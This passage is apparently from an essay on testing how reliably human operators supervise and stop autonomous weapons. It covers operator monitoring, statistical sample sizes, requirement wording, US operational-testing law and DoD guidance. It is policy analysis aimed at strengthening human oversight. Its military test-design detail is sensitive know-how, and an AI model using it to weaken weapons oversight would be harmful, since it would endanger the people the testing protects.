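A second operator could reduce the failures to 0.8 per 100 if the two were paired at random and made unrelated mistakes. But if half of the failures came from a display that misleads everyone, both operators would miss those, and 4.7 failures per 100 would remain. The second operator should therefore have a separate stop control and, if possible, a different source of information. Using two operators requires twice as many people, and a crew may also lose time if the two have to discuss what they see.

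If the weapon needs an operator's approval before each attack, it will not attack when the operator responds too late. If six of the nine failures come from late responses and three from operators who wrongly think the target is valid, this requirement would prevent the six but not the three. But operators would also respond too late for 6 per cent of valid targets, so the weapon would not attack those either, which could be disastrous for a missile-defence battery. The requirement would also make the weapon semi-autonomous in effect. A crew that has to confirm hundreds of attacks may start to confirm them out of habit, which could increase the number of wrong approvals.

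### Monitoring the operator

A weapon could also monitor its operator for signs that they are no longer fit, such as long blinks, a changed pulse or slow answers to routine prompts. It could then alert the commander, request a replacement or hold fire. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists systems that respond to stress and workload among the potential benefits of its methods for testing human-machine teams.

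Under the table's assumptions, three of the nine failures occur when the operator is drowsy, and the monitor prevents 2.4 of them by detecting 80 per cent of these cases and making the weapon hold fire. But it may also produce so many false alarms that crews soon learn to ignore it. If operators are drowsy in 5 per cent of checks, and the monitor also flags 10 per cent of alert operators, 1,000 checks will give 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones.

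Operators' bodies also differ, so a threshold based on the average pulse or blink rate might flag one alert person all night and miss another who is nearly asleep. The system could compare each operator with their own rested measurements, but someone would have to collect these and keep them up to date. Response time to prompts is probably a better measure than pulse, because it is closer to the skill the operator needs. But it shows only that the operator is awake, and someone who answers every prompt can still misunderstand the radar picture.

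Holding fire is dangerous in missile defence, so the weapon may have to pass control to another crew instead. A weapon that changes modes by itself can also cause the kind of confusion that Hawley blames for the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003. The system should therefore alert the operator and the commander to each mode change, and testers should include these changes in their trials.

Operators may object to giving their employer a record of their health and tiredness. If a commander can use that record to punish them, some will try to cheat the sensors. The system could reasonably keep the raw measurements private and send the commander only a message that the operator needs relief.

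### A model requirement

The requirement "A trained operator can stop the weapon" is met even if only one excellent operator can do it, once, when little else is happening. A full requirement has to specify the elements below. The numbers are illustrative.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Population | A random sample of all certified operators, including conscripts and recalled reservists |
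| Conditions | Any hour of a six-hour watch, day or night, with the normal display, a failed data link and no advance warning |
| Window | 20 seconds from the first sign of the mistake on the display |
| Average success | Operators shall stop at least 95 per cent of mistaken engagements |
| Spread | At least nine operators in ten shall each stop 90 per cent |
| Unnecessary stops | Operators shall stop no more than 5 per cent of valid engagements |
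| Confidence | The test shall support each of these rates with 95 per cent confidence |

Random selection keeps a manufacturer from sending its best crew. The window starts at the first sign of trouble because, if it started at the alarm, a weapon that raised the alarm late could still meet the requirement as long as operators had time to react afterward. Without a limit on unnecessary stops, operators could pass by stopping everything.

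Simpkiss advises against compound requirements, which are costly to defend and put into practice. The average, the spread and the unnecessary stops should therefore be three separate requirements for the same population and conditions. In the Air Force format, each requirement has a threshold, which the system "shall" meet, and a more ambitious objective, which it "should" meet. The threshold for average success could be 95 per cent and the objective 99.

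The format also requires a reason for each number. Simpkiss gives the example of a wearable display that an enemy must not be able to see at night from 10 to 50 metres away. The light matters little beyond 50 metres, and operators stop using the device within 10 metres of an enemy. A 20-second window needs an equally concrete justification, such as the time between the first visible sign of a mistake and the last moment when the weapon can abort.

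### How many operators to test

Suppose operators stop every mistaken engagement in 300 trials. If their true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls below 5 per cent when *p* is above about 1 per cent, so the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. For an error-free test, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

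But several trials by one person aren't independent. An operator who handles the first false track well will probably handle the next one well too, so the second trial adds less information than a trial with somebody new. If each operator does *m* trials and the correlation between two trials by the same person is *r*, a common correction is

effective number of trials = total trials / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

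The table assumes a correlation of 0.1 and no failures.

| Operators | Trials each | Total trials | Effective trials | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 77 | 4% |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 214 | 1.4% |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1% |
| 60 | 30 | 1,800 | 462 | 0.65% |

More trials can't make up for having only ten operators. However many they do, the effective number of trials stays below 10 / 0.1 = 100, so the test can't establish a failure rate below 3 per cent.

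The correction is approximate. Another common model, in which each operator has a fixed failure rate drawn from a beta distribution, gives about 2.2 per cent for the ten operators and 1.2 per cent for the 60 who do five trials each, so the larger group still gives better evidence. An error-free test can't be used to estimate the correlation, because every operator has the same result. The tester has to estimate it from earlier tests or make the trials hard enough to produce some failures.

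The number of operators tested matters even more for measuring the spread between operators. If all ten operators in a sample are good enough, as many as 26 per cent of the user population could still fall short. If all 60 operators in a sample are good enough, that figure falls to 5 per cent. But five trials are too few to show that an individual is good enough. Someone who fails 10 per cent of the time has a 59 per cent chance of completing five trials without a failure, but only a 4 per cent chance of completing 30.

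A test of the model requirement might therefore use 60 operators and 30 trials each. To meet the requirement for the average, the operators could fail to stop the mistake in no more than about 63 of the 1,800 trials, or 3.5 per cent. This limit is stricter than the required 5 per cent because the sample might do better by chance than operators in general. To meet the requirement for the spread, at most one of the 60 could stop fewer than 27 of 30 mistakes. The test would leave some uncertainty about individuals, since an operator who stops only 80 per cent of mistakes in the long run would still stop 27 or more of 30 about one time in eight.

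Testing this way would take 1,800 hours at the screen, because with one mistaken engagement an hour, each of the 60 operators would need five six-hour watches. Testers could finish in 150 hours by presenting a mistake every five minutes, but people notice frequent errors more reliably than rare ones, so the test would overstate how well operators catch mistakes. One compromise is to test all the operators at the faster rate and some of them at a realistic rate as well, to estimate how much the faster rate raises their scores.

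Operators in the same unit may share an instructor, habits and misunderstandings. Sixty people from one battalion can therefore provide less evidence than 60 from 20 units. If operators act as a crew, the tester should count crews instead of individuals.

### US law on operational testing

US law already requires more than a demonstration by the manufacturer. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for use in combat by "typical military users". The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, still reports to Congress under this law, most recently in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

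Under the U.S. Code's *Chapter 307—Test and Evaluation*, the Pentagon can't take a major weapon system beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed operational testing. The director of operational testing must approve the test plan for a major programme in writing, then tell Congress whether the test was adequate and whether it confirmed that the weapon was suitable for combat. An assessment based only on computer models, simulation or design documents doesn't count as operational testing. The manufacturer's employees may take part only in the roles that the Pentagon plans to give them in combat.

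These rules address several ways to make a test too easy. But "typical" is too vague when operators differ widely. A tester could choose 20 operators with average scores and reasonably call them typical, even though the sample would include none of the weakest operators. The wording also concerns what the test must determine, so it doesn't directly require a random sample of users. The Pentagon could improve on these rules by reporting results for the weakest tenth of operators as well as the average.

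The ban on full production also applies only to major programmes. A small drone may cost too little to qualify, even if the armed forces buy it in large numbers. If the Pentagon puts a major weapon into operational use before the final production decision, the law requires the director to report on the tests as soon as practicable.

### Test guidance for AI-enabled weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testers to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions it was built for. Testers must also evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. The operator of an operator-supervised weapon has a similar task, but the manual lets each programme set the required success rate.

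One of the manual's rules for testing AI models is to reserve some test data that developers never see. Testers could apply it to people by withholding some scenarios from both instructors and trainees.

The manual doesn't yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. The Pentagon intends to add them when suitable test methods mature. Until then, the guidance is least complete in an area where weapons that use either may most need testing.

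The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guide to testing during development, emphasises calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how well the system works. The department's guidebook on autonomous systems, published the same year, recommends testing people under different levels of stress, workload and fatigue. When an operator supervises a weapon, testers should check whether the system raises an alarm and how well the operator responds. When an operator approves each action, testers should focus on whether the interface supports an informed decision. The guidebook also says that evaluating an operator and system as a team takes more than asking users for their opinions.

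One of its more practical proposals is task-based certification. Testers certify an autonomous system for a few tasks and add others as evidence accumulates, much as a person earns qualifications in stages. Certification could also specify which operators may use the system for each task. Testers might approve a drone to attack other drones over the sea with conscript operators, but to attack trucks on land only with experienced crews. Before letting conscripts use the drone against trucks, the force would have to run a new test with them.

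The guidebook is advisory, and its tools for comparing autonomous systems with human performance standards were still in development. Retesting after a software update matters even when the new version performs better on its own, because a skilled operator may no longer predict its behavior correctly.

### Testing without real danger

People in a test know that nobody will die if they make a mistake, so they may not respond as they would in combat. The guidebook lists this kind of problem among the limits of its methods, which assume that human responses are predictable and generalise from one situation to another. It notes that these assumptions may not hold in stressful or rapidly changing conditions.

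Operators could perform worse or better in war than in tests. Fear may cause an operator to misread the screen, but a crew expecting real missiles may stay more alert than volunteers in a dull simulation. Testers therefore can't assume that performance in war will be, say, 10 per cent worse. They can reproduce some of the difficulties of war, including noise, heat, heavy radio traffic, jamming and lack of sleep. They can also hide the purpose of a trial, for instance by telling a crew that it is a test of a communications update.

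Making people believe that the danger is real is harder to justify. The Norwegian exercise came close by leading tired lieutenants to think they had live ammunition, but such a deception can distress people and works poorly once others hear about it. Even then, a test cannot easily reproduce the effect of losing a friend the day before or seeing a child near the target. A test that shows operators applying the official rule to a simulated family is only weak evidence that they would apply it to a real one.

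Armed forces can partly compensate with a safety margin. If operators must respond within 20 seconds in war, a test could allow them only 15. Operators who pass could then take 30 per cent longer in combat and still respond within 19.5 seconds. This margin allows for slower reactions, but it doesn't prevent an operator from becoming convinced that a friendly aircraft is an enemy.

Data from actual use can reveal problems that testers didn't expect. Israeli commanders used data recorders on their Patriots in 1991, and the Army learned from the data that the search area was drifting. US commanders also had portable recorders but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut down the system. The original design should therefore include a recorder that can't interfere with the weapon.

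Such data won't replace the controlled trials. If an armed force has five mistaken engagements a year, it will need 60 years to collect 300. But it can learn within days that crews are working ten-hour watches instead of six-hour ones, that half of them are reservists, or that a computer has been running for longer than anyone tested. The weapon can track the computer's running time automatically and display how many hours are left before the crew should restart it.
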